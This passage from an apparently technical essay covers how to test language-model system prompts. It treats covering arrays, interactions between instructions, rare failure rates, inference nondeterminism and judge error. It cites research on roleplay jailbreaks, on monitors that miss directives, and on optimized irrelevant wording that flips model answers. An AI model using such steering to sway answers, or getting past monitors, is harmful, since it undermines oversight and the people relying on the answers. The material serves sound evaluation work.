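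Harm and poor role fit each made a directive easier to detect when varied alone. When the analysis included both, role fit accounted for the effect (a coefficient of −8.66 per standard deviation) and harm made no significant difference (+1.45). This is confounding rather than interaction. The two factors vary together, so a test of one picks up the effect of the other. This matters for safety because a monitor that looks reliable on harmful directives may be less reliable when the directive suits the role.

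Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that how much one component of a role-play prompt affects refusal depends on which other components are present.

Outside safety, the combined effect is often smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, placed indirect hints about a user's race, gender or age in a conversation and then asked five open models for film recommendations. They measured how far the plots of the recommended films shifted from those in a neutral conversation. With hints about two characteristics, the shift was 28 to 38 per cent smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which can't be negative. If any change to the conversation replaces a film or two, the sum counts that incidental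 change twice. Most comparisons showed no significant interaction between particular hints, and only 12 interactions remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Instructions to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping.

The overlap is even simpler when an instruction is repeated. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) puts the same instruction in any combination of three places in a prompt. A text-similarity score averaged 73.4 per cent with one copy and 74.8 with two. The reported interactions are strongly negative because the first copy accounts for nearly all of the score, but the analysis assigns a score of zero to the prompt without the instruction, which makes the first copy's contribution look as large as possible. None of the interactions was significant for accuracy. By contrast, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found no detectable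 interaction among three kinds of sales cue shown to an AI shopper.

### Conditions written into a prompt

All these experiments use two or three factors, but an instruction can refer to any number. Suppose the airline's application adds four lines to the system prompt giving the customer's country, the contact channel, the loyalty tier and the type of fare. Somebody then adds a sentence for a short promotion and forgets to remove it: "Promise a refund only if the country is Germany, the channel is telephone, the tier is gold and the fare is flexible." If the model follows the sentence exactly, the unwanted promise appears only when all four values are present, so the trigger combination has four members. Adding "and the flight leaves on a Sunday" to the condition would increase the number to five.

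An author can keep adding settings to a condition until it mentions them all. A condition that names a value for each of k on/off settings holds for one of their 2ᵏ patterns. A covering array of strength t is guaranteed to include that pattern only if k is at most t. The thirteen-test array from the word-processor example misses at least three of the 16 patterns of any four options. If the condition mentions all ten options, only one configuration in 1,024 satisfies it, and guaranteeing coverage requires testing all 1,024.

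Exceptions have the same effect. Under the instruction "Never promise a refund, unless the airline cancelled the flight, except on charter fares", the model may promise a refund only if the airline cancelled the flight and the fare is not a charter fare. Each further exception can add another condition. In testing terms, an exception masks the behaviour that the rest of the sentence would produce.

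Real prompts contain long conditions. In Litvak's extended domain rule, the model first checks whether the sender's domain matches the link. If it does, the model must also judge whether the domain is well known, whether the email avoids asking for sensitive actions and whether its context is plausible. In effect, an email should pass only if it meets all four conditions. These conditions are properties of the input, not settings, but a tester who turned them into factors would face the same combinations.

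Ordinary programs can contain such conditions too. A programmer can join ten tests with "and" in a single line, and the resulting fault would need ten settings. Under the interaction rule, such faults are possible but rare, and the counts of branching conditions in avionics software help to explain why. Conditions in system prompts may be longer, since an author can extend one with only a few words. Testers would need similar counts of those conditions to apply the rule to prompts.

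A model may also fail to follow a long condition exactly. If the airline's assistant overlooks the type of fare, three values are enough to trigger the promise, and an array of strength 3 will include them together. Litvak saw something similar when a prompt told models to decide "primarily" by matching domains and many treated the match as nearly decisive. Such errors can reduce the number of values needed to trigger a failure, which makes it easier to find. They can also make the failure intermittent, so one run of a test that includes those values may not reveal it.

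A tester can find a written condition by reading the instructions. For the sentence about German customers, they can list its four values and add a test that contains all of them. This resembles reading the branches in a program's code, and it may catch a trigger that involves many values with far fewer tests than a stronger array would need. It wouldn't have helped with the two security-focused prompts, because nothing in their text indicates that recall will fall when an operator combines them.

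### Not additive, not monotonic, not low-order

The experiments bear on three assumptions a tester might make. The first is that effects are additive, and its failure is the least damaging to testing. Litvak, Nawal and colleagues, and *SameFact* all found departures from additivity in safety measurements, and Jadhav and colleagues found them in code generation. GPT-4.1 came close to additivity in the programming experiment, but it had the largest three-way interaction in points among the three commercial models in the tool experiment. An operator therefore can't treat additivity as a fixed property of a model. A covering array doesn't depend on additivity, because it runs instructions together, and a bad result from a pair can appear in a test even if nobody could have predicted it.

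Effects are monotonic if an instruction always pushes the result in the same direction, whatever else the prompt contains. If this were true and outcomes were measured precisely, eleven tests would show the direction of each of ten optional sentences (one test with none of them and one with each alone). A twelfth test could then combine every sentence that makes the result worse, and no other configuration could be worse than that one. The reversals in the two Gemini models show that this shortcut isn't safe. The security-minded user prompt improves recall by itself but lowers it when combined with the security-minded system prompt. *SameFact* supports the same conclusion for a different safety measure. A few clear reversals refute a general assumption of monotonicity, though they don't show how often an operator will encounter one.

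Covering arrays rely on small groups of settings accounting for the failures. Departures from additivity or monotonicity are little evidence of whether they do. Litvak's experiment has only two prompt factors, so it can't reveal a three-way interaction, however large its effects are. Every pairwise array of those two factors also includes the combination of both warnings. The tool experiment provides evidence of a three-way interaction, most clearly in GPT-4.1, subject to the doubts about how the requests were written. This is a reason not to rely on pairs alone, but it doesn't show that interactions continue to grow with four, five or six instructions.

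Written conditions prove that a trigger can involve any number of settings, so no fixed strength below the total number of settings is guaranteed to suffice for every prompt. Measuring how often large triggers occur would take factorial experiments with many requests. If each instruction is either on or off, separating a four-way interaction from smaller ones takes 16 prompts and separating a six-way interaction takes 64, and each prompt needs enough requests to estimate a rate. Neither Litvak nor Nawal and colleagues went beyond three factors in their factorial experiments, and neither tested the newest flagship models.

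## If the effects of wording simply add up, does testing small combinations work?

Whole instructions can reverse each other's effects, as the two security warnings did. Smaller wording choices, such as which of two paraphrases to use, seem to combine more simply. If their effects on a model's answer just add up, there are no interactions to look for, yet a covering array can still miss every failure, even at a strength far beyond what anyone would use.

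### Weak cues that change an answer

*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, August 2026) measures how far irrelevant text can sway a model's answer. The prompts are built from templates with 10 to 20 slots, and each slot has a fixed list of possible fillings, called cues. One template is a twenty-sentence story about a walk in the woods, with ten paraphrases of each sentence. Another is the same story with a choice of typos in each sentence. The third is a list of ten animals drawn from 200, and the fourth is a block of technical metadata with 12 fields. One of three questions follows the text, each with two permitted answers: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious.

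The story with paraphrases alone allows 10²⁰ prompts. For each pairing of template and question, the researchers ran 12,000 random prompts on each of 16 open models. They calculated the log-odds of one answer against the other directly from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers. They then fitted an additive model,

predicted log-odds = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L),

where L is the number of slots, β₀ is a baseline and βᵢ(sᵢ) is the effect of putting the cue sᵢ in slot i. On prompts that they had kept out of the fitting, the median R² was about 0.75, so in a typical setting the sum accounted for three quarters of the variation in log-odds. The fit was best for metadata and worst for typos.

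Boix-Adsera and Tessler then predicted the log-odds for prompts that nobody had run, ran the 100 with the highest predictions and the 100 with the lowest, and kept the most extreme result at each end. The gap between these two results, called the steering range, averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. In a shorter, six-sentence version of the story, Qwen3 8B answered yes to the moral question 6 per cent of the time with the original wording. One set of paraphrases raised this to 99.93 per cent and another lowered it to 0.000024 per cent.

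These changes rarely came from one powerful phrase. If gᵢ is the contribution of slot i to the predicted gap between the two extreme prompts, the effective number of slots is

(Σgᵢ)² / Σgᵢ²,

which equals the number of slots when all contribute equally, and 1 when a single slot does all the work. In the researchers' examples it was 9.3 out of 10 for a list of animals, 17.6 out of 20 for paraphrases and 16.9 out of 20 for typos. Metadata was the main exception. In one example the effective number was 4.0 out of 12, because a field named "priority" accounted for much of the gap.

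Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so the researchers had to sample their answers and fit the additive model to the results. The table shows the most extreme prompts they found for four commercial models. The percentages are estimated from 100 new answers to each prompt.

| Model | Cues | Answer counted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | Yes, it is conscious | 0 | 100 |
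| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Prefers 5 | 1 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos | Yes to the moral question | 31 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees with causing the harm | 8 | 76 |

For the first three models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose pairings in which random prompts produced both answers reasonably often. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they used different cues and a different form of the question. The table therefore shows that irrelevant wording can flip the answers of current reasoning models, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

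All of these were forced choices, and none involved harmful behaviour, so the study doesn't show that paraphrasing a system prompt can make a model dangerous. A preference between 5 and 7 is arbitrary, whereas developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests. A model can also promise a refund in thousands of ways, so the log-odds of a promise are much harder to measure than those of a single digit. But the study gives testers a well-measured case in which many weak effects mostly add up, and they can calculate the consequences for a covering array.

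### A trigger with seventeen members

Suppose the airline's system prompt has twenty sentences, each available in two wordings with the same meaning. In every sentence one wording raises the log-odds of an unwanted refund promise by 0.6, and the other lowers them by 0.6. Call the wording that raises them "aligned". The baseline is −8, so a prompt with k aligned wordings has

log-odds = −8 + 0.6k − 0.6(20 − k) = 1.2k − 20.

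In a typical prompt, ten of the twenty sentences are aligned, and the model promises a refund in about one conversation in 3,000. Aligning one more sentence raises this to about one in 900, so no sentence looks dangerous on its own. But when all twenty are aligned, the log-odds are 4 and the failure rate is 98 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the range is similar to what the experiments found. The highest and lowest prompts are 24 apart in log-odds, and the standard deviation among random prompts is 0.6 × √20 ≈ 2.7, so the range is about nine times the standard deviation. For n equal cues with two values each, this ratio is always 2√n, so when many small effects add up, the range should be many times the random spread.

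Suppose the airline counts a prompt as failing when its failure rate exceeds 50 per cent. The log-odds must then be above zero, which takes at least 17 aligned wordings. The number of such prompts is

C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20) = 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 1,351,

out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, or about one in 776. Any 17 aligned wordings are enough, whatever the other three sentences say. Sixteen are not, because with the other four unaligned the rate is only 31 per cent. The trigger combination therefore has 17 members, although every effect is a separate, first-order effect and the statistical interaction on the log-odds scale is exactly zero.

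As in the complaint example, the trigger changes with the limit that the airline sets.

| Failure rate to exceed | Aligned wordings needed | Prompts above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 431,910 (41%) |
| 1% | 13 | 137,980 (13%) |
| 5% | 15 | 21,700 (2.1%) |
| 50% | 17 | 1,351 (0.13%) |
| 95% | 20 | 1 |

At the strictest limit, the trigger still has 11 members, but 41 per cent of all prompts exceed the limit, so almost any small set of tests would include one that does. The difficulty at this limit is measuring a rate of 0.1 per cent. At the looser limits, failing prompts are rare enough that an array can miss them.

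### A strength-16 array that finds nothing

With a limit of 50 per cent, an array of strength 16 can miss all 1,351 failing prompts. One such array has a row for every prompt with at most 16 aligned wordings. It has strength 16 because any wordings of any 16 sentences appear together in the row that gives the remaining four sentences their unaligned wordings. No row fails, because a prompt needs at least 17 aligned wordings to fail.

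This array has 1,047,225 rows. A tester who ran it would try 99.87 per cent of all possible prompts and cover every combination of 16 wordings without seeing a failing prompt. The same construction works at the strengths people use in practice. The 1,351 prompts with at most three aligned wordings cover every three-way combination, and none of them produces a refund promise more than once in ten million conversations. An array is guaranteed to include a failing prompt only at strength 17 or higher, which requires at least 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tests.

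A tester might object that no sensible array is so lopsided. Kokkala, Meagher and Naserasr (2019) note in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* that in every pairwise case whose minimum size was then known, some array of that size is uniform, meaning each value appears about equally often in each column. The average row in such an array has about ten aligned wordings.

Balancing the tests still does little to help find failing prompts. If the tester doesn't know which wordings are aligned and assigns the labels 0 and 1 by coin toss, each test in effect uses a random prompt, which has a 1 in 776 chance of being a failing one. Eight tests are enough to cover every pair of values across 20 two-valued settings, but the chance of finding a failing prompt with them is at most about 1 per cent. With 100 tests it is at most 13 per cent, even if the tester could measure each prompt's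 failure rate perfectly.

Small combinations would work well if a few sentences had most of the influence. Suppose that three sentences contribute ±4 each and the other seventeen have no effect. The baseline is still −8 and the worst prompt still fails 98 per cent of the time, but the trigger now has only three members, so every array of strength 3 contains it. Additivity holds in both this case and the earlier one, but they differ in how many settings share the effect. The effective number of slots measures this, and is 3 here and 20 in the earlier case. The interaction rule's small triggers correspond to the concentrated case, while most of Boix-Adsera and Tessler's examples resemble the diffuse one.

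### Predicting a prompt that nobody has run

Additivity does help a tester who uses it to make predictions. The twenty-sentence example has only 21 unknowns, which are the baseline and the effect of each sentence. Changing one sentence at a time works here because the effects are additive, although reversals between instructions ruled it out earlier. If the tester can measure log-odds exactly, 21 prompts are enough to predict the fully aligned prompt's failure rate of 98 per cent, and a 22nd can check that prediction. The eight pairwise tests can't replace the 21 prompts because they give eight equations for 21 unknowns.

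An additive model, unlike a covering array, assumes that effects combine by a particular rule, but it can handle triggers of any size. It also describes the whole set of prompts, not just the worst one. In the example, random prompts fail 0.7 per cent of the time on average, about twenty times the rate of a typical prompt. The 13 per cent of prompts with at least 13 aligned wordings produce about 90 per cent of the failures.

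*ContextCite* (2024) explains a language model's response by removing different parts of the context, recording how the probability of the response changes, and fitting a linear model in which most parts have no effect. Because few parts matter, a small number of removals is enough for a faithful fit.

A fit may also hold after some changes to the rest of the prompt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded the text around a list of animals in 15 ways for two models. The rewordings shifted the models' overall preference between 5 and 7, but the relation between the animals' combined scores and the answer stayed nearly the same. A tester might therefore need to re-estimate only the baseline after such a change. But the size of a trigger depends on the baseline as well as on the airline's twenty sentences. If new text around those sentences raised the baseline from −8 to −4, the trigger would shrink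 from 17 members to 14, and the share of failing prompts would rise from 0.13 to 5.8 per cent.

Cues can also carry over to other models. Across the 16 open models, prompts optimized on one model usually moved another in the same direction. This was clearest for animals and held only in some cases for paraphrases and metadata. An operator could use an open model to choose promising tests for a commercial one, but would still have to run those tests on the commercial model.

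### Small interactions and a wrong prediction

To measure interactions directly, Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave each of ten slots only two possible animals and ran all 1,024 lists. This full factorial experiment has ten factors, far more than the two or three in the safety experiments. If xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which animal is in slot i, the log-odds are exactly a sum of terms c_S × (the product of xᵢ over the slots in S), with one term for each set S of slots. The share of the variation due to interactions of order k is the sum of c_S² over all sets of k slots, divided by the sum of c_S² over all non-empty sets.

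For Qwen2.5 7B, single animals accounted for 87.3 per cent of the variation on average, pairs for another 9.5 per cent, and larger combinations for the remaining 3 per cent or so. For Llama 3.1 8B, single animals and pairs together accounted for 95.2 per cent. The share shrank steadily as combinations got larger, including in lists of 12 and 14 animals, and the pattern was similar when each slot held a sentence with two possible wordings. This evidence covers two kinds of cue and only the question about 5 and 7. *SPEX* (2025), which explains outputs by hiding parts of the input, also reports that only a few terms are important and that these tend to involve few parts.

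The effects of some wording don't simply add up. Malmqvist's *Investigating Linguistic Steering* found that adjectives in prompts for GPT-4o mini could amplify, dampen or reverse each other's effects. In Qin and colleagues' template experiment on the words of a question, 60 to 80 per cent of the sizeable effects were unstable even where the model's answer stayed the same. These results may differ from those for the animals partly because the animals had nothing to do with the question that followed them.

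Even tiny interactions between sentences can make an additive model's predictions badly wrong for extreme prompts. In the twenty-sentence example, suppose that each pair of sentences also lowers the log-odds by 0.05 when both wordings are aligned or both are unaligned, and raises them by 0.05 otherwise. These interactions nearly cancel on random prompts, so an additive model would have an R² of 94 per cent. It would still predict a failure rate of 98 per cent for the fully aligned prompt. But each of that prompt's 190 pairs lowers the log-odds, by 9.5 in total, so its true failure rate is 0.4 per cent. No prompt has a failure rate above 2 per cent. If the interactions had the opposite sign, the additive model would underestimate the danger instead.

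This is a worst case, because interactions with random signs would typically shift the extreme by only about 0.7. But R² on random prompts doesn't distinguish between the two situations, so a tester has to run the prompts with the most extreme predictions. Boix-Adsera and Tessler did this and found that the predictions often held far outside the random sample. However, a fit is weak evidence about kinds of prompt that the sample didn't contain. When they fitted the model to lists of ten different animals and then allowed animals to repeat, the predictions generally became worse.

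A failure to detect interactions also doesn't prove that they are too small to matter. *A Cue's Hidden Price* used only six pairs of products to test combinations of sales cues. Its confidence interval for the interaction between customer popularity and expert endorsement runs from −0.53 to 1.17 in log-odds, so the study could easily have missed an interaction larger than the 0.05 in the example.

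### Rates near 0 or 100 per cent

Near 0 or 100 per cent, the same step in log-odds changes the probability very little. Moving from log-odds of 4 to 8 raises a failure rate from 98.2 to 99.97 per cent, which a tester who only counts failures could hardly notice. In the shopping experiment, when two products cost the same, GPT-4o chose the one with a neutral added sentence 99 per cent of the time, and the one described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers 100 per cent of the time. Raising the price of the product with the added sentence revealed a much larger difference between the two sentences. The neutral sentence lost its advantage at a premium of about 2 per cent, and the best-seller claim at about 13 per cent.

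The price difference brought the choices back into a range where both outcomes occurred. An airline could similarly test its sentences with unusually insistent customers, so that refund promises become common enough to compare. It would then have to assume that the sentences have the same effects with ordinary customers.

For safety, the low end of the probability scale matters more. Suppose the baseline in the twenty-sentence example is −14 instead of −8. A random prompt then produces a refund promise about once in 40,000 conversations. A tester who ran 12,000 random prompts once each would expect 0.3 failures, too few to fit a model to. Yet the fully aligned prompt would still fail 12 per cent of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. *Quantifying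 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) warns that direct evaluation lacks the resolution to estimate rare, severe behaviours precisely.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler could measure a probability of 0.000024 per cent because they read it directly from an open model choosing between two short answers. Where that isn't possible, one alternative is importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling and a method that extrapolates from the models' internal scores both beat plain sampling in small models. To use importance sampling for the airline, the tester would choose aligned wordings more often, but would first need some idea which wordings those are.

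Another approach extrapolates from the worst results in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation and extends it to larger numbers of queries. The paper cautions that a forecast from ten scores is sensitive to chance and that the sample may not reach the extreme part of the distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) divided 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each) into 30 per cent for evaluation and 70 per cent for a simulated deployment. Estimates from the first group reliably approximated the risk that the second, which held the same kind of queries, would contain one above a given level of harm. The airline's fully aligned prompt would turn up about once in a million random draws, so a forecast from a few thousand prompts would have to extrapolate far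 beyond its sample to reach it.

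## What does one test show when the same prompt can give different answers?

The twenty-sentence example treated each prompt's failure rate as known, but a tester sees only one answer at a time. If the airline's assistant promises a refund in 8 per cent of complaint conversations, a single test of that configuration has a 92 per cent chance of passing, so a pass is weak evidence about how the assistant will answer the next customer.

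### How a model chooses its next token

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software around it converts the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step called sampling. A number called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all tokens j.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent, and at temperature 0.5 they are 98.8 and 1.2 per cent. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

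Temperature 0 seems to restore the repeatable outcomes that covering arrays assume, but it can make some failures more frequent. If the token that begins a refund promise has a probability of 10 per cent after some request, temperature 0 removes the promise, but if the probability is 60 per cent, temperature 0 makes the promise certain. At temperature 0, each request always passes or always fails, so the configuration's failure rate is the share of requests that fail.

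### Temperature 0 on a shared server

Most servers lack even this much repeatability. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

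The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chips divide up the additions. A busy server can therefore produce slightly different scores from a quiet one for the same prompt. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then chooses every later token based on different text.

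When Thinking Machines Lab made the additions follow the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The lab rejects the explanation many engineers had given, that answers vary because processors finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results.

The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version with an average slowdown of 34 per cent, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *LLM-42* that the fix slows every request on the server, including those that don't need a repeatable answer. When one request out of eleven needed one,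 output for all eleven fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates text at full speed and then rechecks the tokens in fixed-size groups, but only for requests that need it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, instead pad every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer, and report 15 to 324 per cent more output than with the 2025 approach.

These remedies have limits. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical answers only on the same hardware and software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows. An operator who rents a model usually can't control the hardware or the software versions it runs on.

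Making a test repeatable also doesn't show how often the prompt fails. The LMSYS software lets each request include a seed, a starting value for the random draws, so that the same request with the same seed gives the same answer at any temperature. This makes a failure easy to replay, but each seed reproduces only one of the possible answers, and customers will receive others.

### How many clean runs exclude a failure rate?

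A cell in the table of test results should therefore hold an estimated failure rate instead of a pass or a fail. If a configuration fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs to make that probability at most 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

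For p = 1 per cent the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean runs. For small p the number of runs is close to 3/p. "95 per cent confidence" means that a configuration with a failure rate of p or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a configuration that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how common safe configurations are.

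The next table applies the formula to the ten optional sentences, for which a 13-row array covers every three-way combination.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs per row | Runs for 13 rows | Runs for all 1,024 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 377 | 29,696 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,887 | 306,176 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 38,935 | 3,066,880 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 389,428 | 30,674,944 |

Testing every prompt would still take about 79 times as many conversations as testing the array, but the array's 13 tests now require 3,887 or 38,935 conversations. If each conversation cost ten cents to run and check, the total would be about $390 or $3,900.

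The guarantee becomes weaker as well. Suppose a combination of three sentences causes a failure in at least 1 per cent of conversations whenever it is present. The array contains that combination in at least one row, so with 299 runs per row the tester has at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. With one run per row, the chance could be as low as 1 per cent.

Simpler triggers need fewer runs because they appear in several rows. Each sentence is present in at least six of the 13 rows and absent from at least six, for the same reason that at least 12 tests are needed. So 50 runs per row, or 650 in all, give at least 300 runs with each sentence present. That is enough to rule out a sentence that causes failures in 1 per cent of the runs that include it.

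Comparisons are more expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each configuration. If a sentence doubles the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, this comes to about 2,300 runs with the sentence and 2,300 without it.

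### Thirteen rows at once

Testing more rows makes a misleading result more likely, but whether the tester must correct for this depends on the claim. Suppose all 13 rows show no failures in 299 runs each, and the airline concludes that every row has a failure rate below 1 per cent. The airline doesn't need to correct for the number of rows, because the conclusion is wrong only if at least one row has a failure rate of 1 per cent or more, and that row had less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures in 299 runs.

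A team that tests 13 prompts in order to pick one with no failures needs to correct for multiple tests. If all 13 fail exactly 1 per cent of the time, there is a 48 per cent chance that at least one of them will have 299 clean runs. The team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 13, but each prompt then needs 554 runs, or 7,202 in total. It takes fewer runs to pick the prompt first and then give it 299 fresh runs.

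Good rows can also fail by chance. A row with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which the airline might accept, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. If all 13 rows had this rate, at least one would fail in 98 per cent of tests. The tester can allow one failure per row and still exclude a rate of 1 per cent, but then each row needs 473 runs instead of 299. A row with the 0.1 per cent rate would then pass 92 per cent of the time instead of 74. The tester has to choose this rule before seeing the results, because adding runs only after a failure would let more bad rows through.

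Comparing the rows with each other produces the most false positives. Thirteen rows form 78 pairs, so even if all their failure rates were equal, about four pairs would show a statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level.

### Three hundred runs of one request

All of these figures are valid only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one request are not independent samples of what customers ask. A failure rate of 1 per cent can mean that every request causes a refund promise once in a hundred runs, or that one request in a hundred causes it every time. In the second case, a tester who runs a single request 299 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Thirty different requests drawn at random and run ten times each would miss the problem 74 per cent of the time, while 300 run once each would miss it only 5 per cent of the time.

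The variance of the measured rate shows why. With m requests and r runs of each,

variance = B/m + W/(m × r),

where B is the variance between requests in their true failure rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same request. More runs per request reduce only the second term. If one request in a hundred always fails, W is zero, and the standard error is 0.6 percentage points with 300 requests but 1.8 with thirty, however often the tester repeats them.

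*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from NIST, defines two rates that a tester might want. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. For benchmark accuracy, the fixed set is the whole population, so the term B/m drops out. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, is then too large. It is valid for generalized accuracy, and running each question several times makes that estimate more precise. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

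Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model as one way to estimate generalized accuracy. This regression gives each question its own difficulty, treated as a random draw from a population of difficulties. In tests on 22 commercial models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages in many cases. It also separates B from W. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guidance in February 2026, gives an example in which a set of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, their accuracy differed less between questions, but their answers to each question varied more.

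This extra precision depends on further assumptions, which evaluators can only partly check. The three benchmarks measure ordinary accuracy, where both right and wrong answers are common. An airline with two failures in 3,887 runs would have almost no data on how difficulty varies between requests, so the fitted model would mostly reflect its assumptions. But the distinction between the two rates applies at any failure rate. A run of a fixed suite with no failures supports a claim only about that suite, unless its requests represent those that customers make.

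### Where to spend the repeated runs

Repeating requests is useful for finding out which ones can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, on two small open models. They ran every prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate experiment.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
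|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in 5 runs that failed in the 150 | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |

Thirty times as many runs barely changed the overall rate, which five runs of so many prompts had already measured well. But the extra runs doubled or tripled the number of prompts known to fail. The formula predicts this, since a prompt that fails 10 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five runs.

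Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater asked whether they could use the five-run results to decide where to look for further failures. They trained a statistical model to predict failures from the text of a prompt, and tested it only on groups of prompts that were not in its training data. Among the prompts that had not yet failed, they picked the 10 per cent with the highest predicted risk. That tenth contained 25.4 per cent of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7 per cent for Gemma, or 2.54 and 1.87 times as many as random choice would find. Picking the prompts whose meaning was closest to prompts that had already failed is a much simpler rule, and it did nearly as well, finding 2.40 and 1.68 times as many as random choice.

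A tester with a fixed budget could use this by running many requests a few times and then repeating those that resemble the failures. The researchers say this doesn't certify the remaining requests, since about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the selected tenth. They also didn't test whether the predictions hold for a changed configuration, as they would need to for a tester to use one row's failures to guide the testing of another. The tester also can't estimate the overall failure rate directly from the failures found this way, because those requests were chosen for being risky.

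### When the judge is wrong

Nobody reads 3,887 conversations by hand if a second model can do it, so the judge's errors enter every cell. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge reports

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

With θ at 1 per cent, a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, the judge reports 1.9 per cent, and more than half of its flags are false. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

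θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The correction fails at low rates, where safety testers most need it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier that compared pairs of review comments was right on 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8 per cent. Any reported rate below 3.2 per cent could therefore consist entirely of false alarms, and the researchers set the corrected value to zero for such rates. To show that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need the judge to flag none of 2,995 responses that people had checked and found acceptable.

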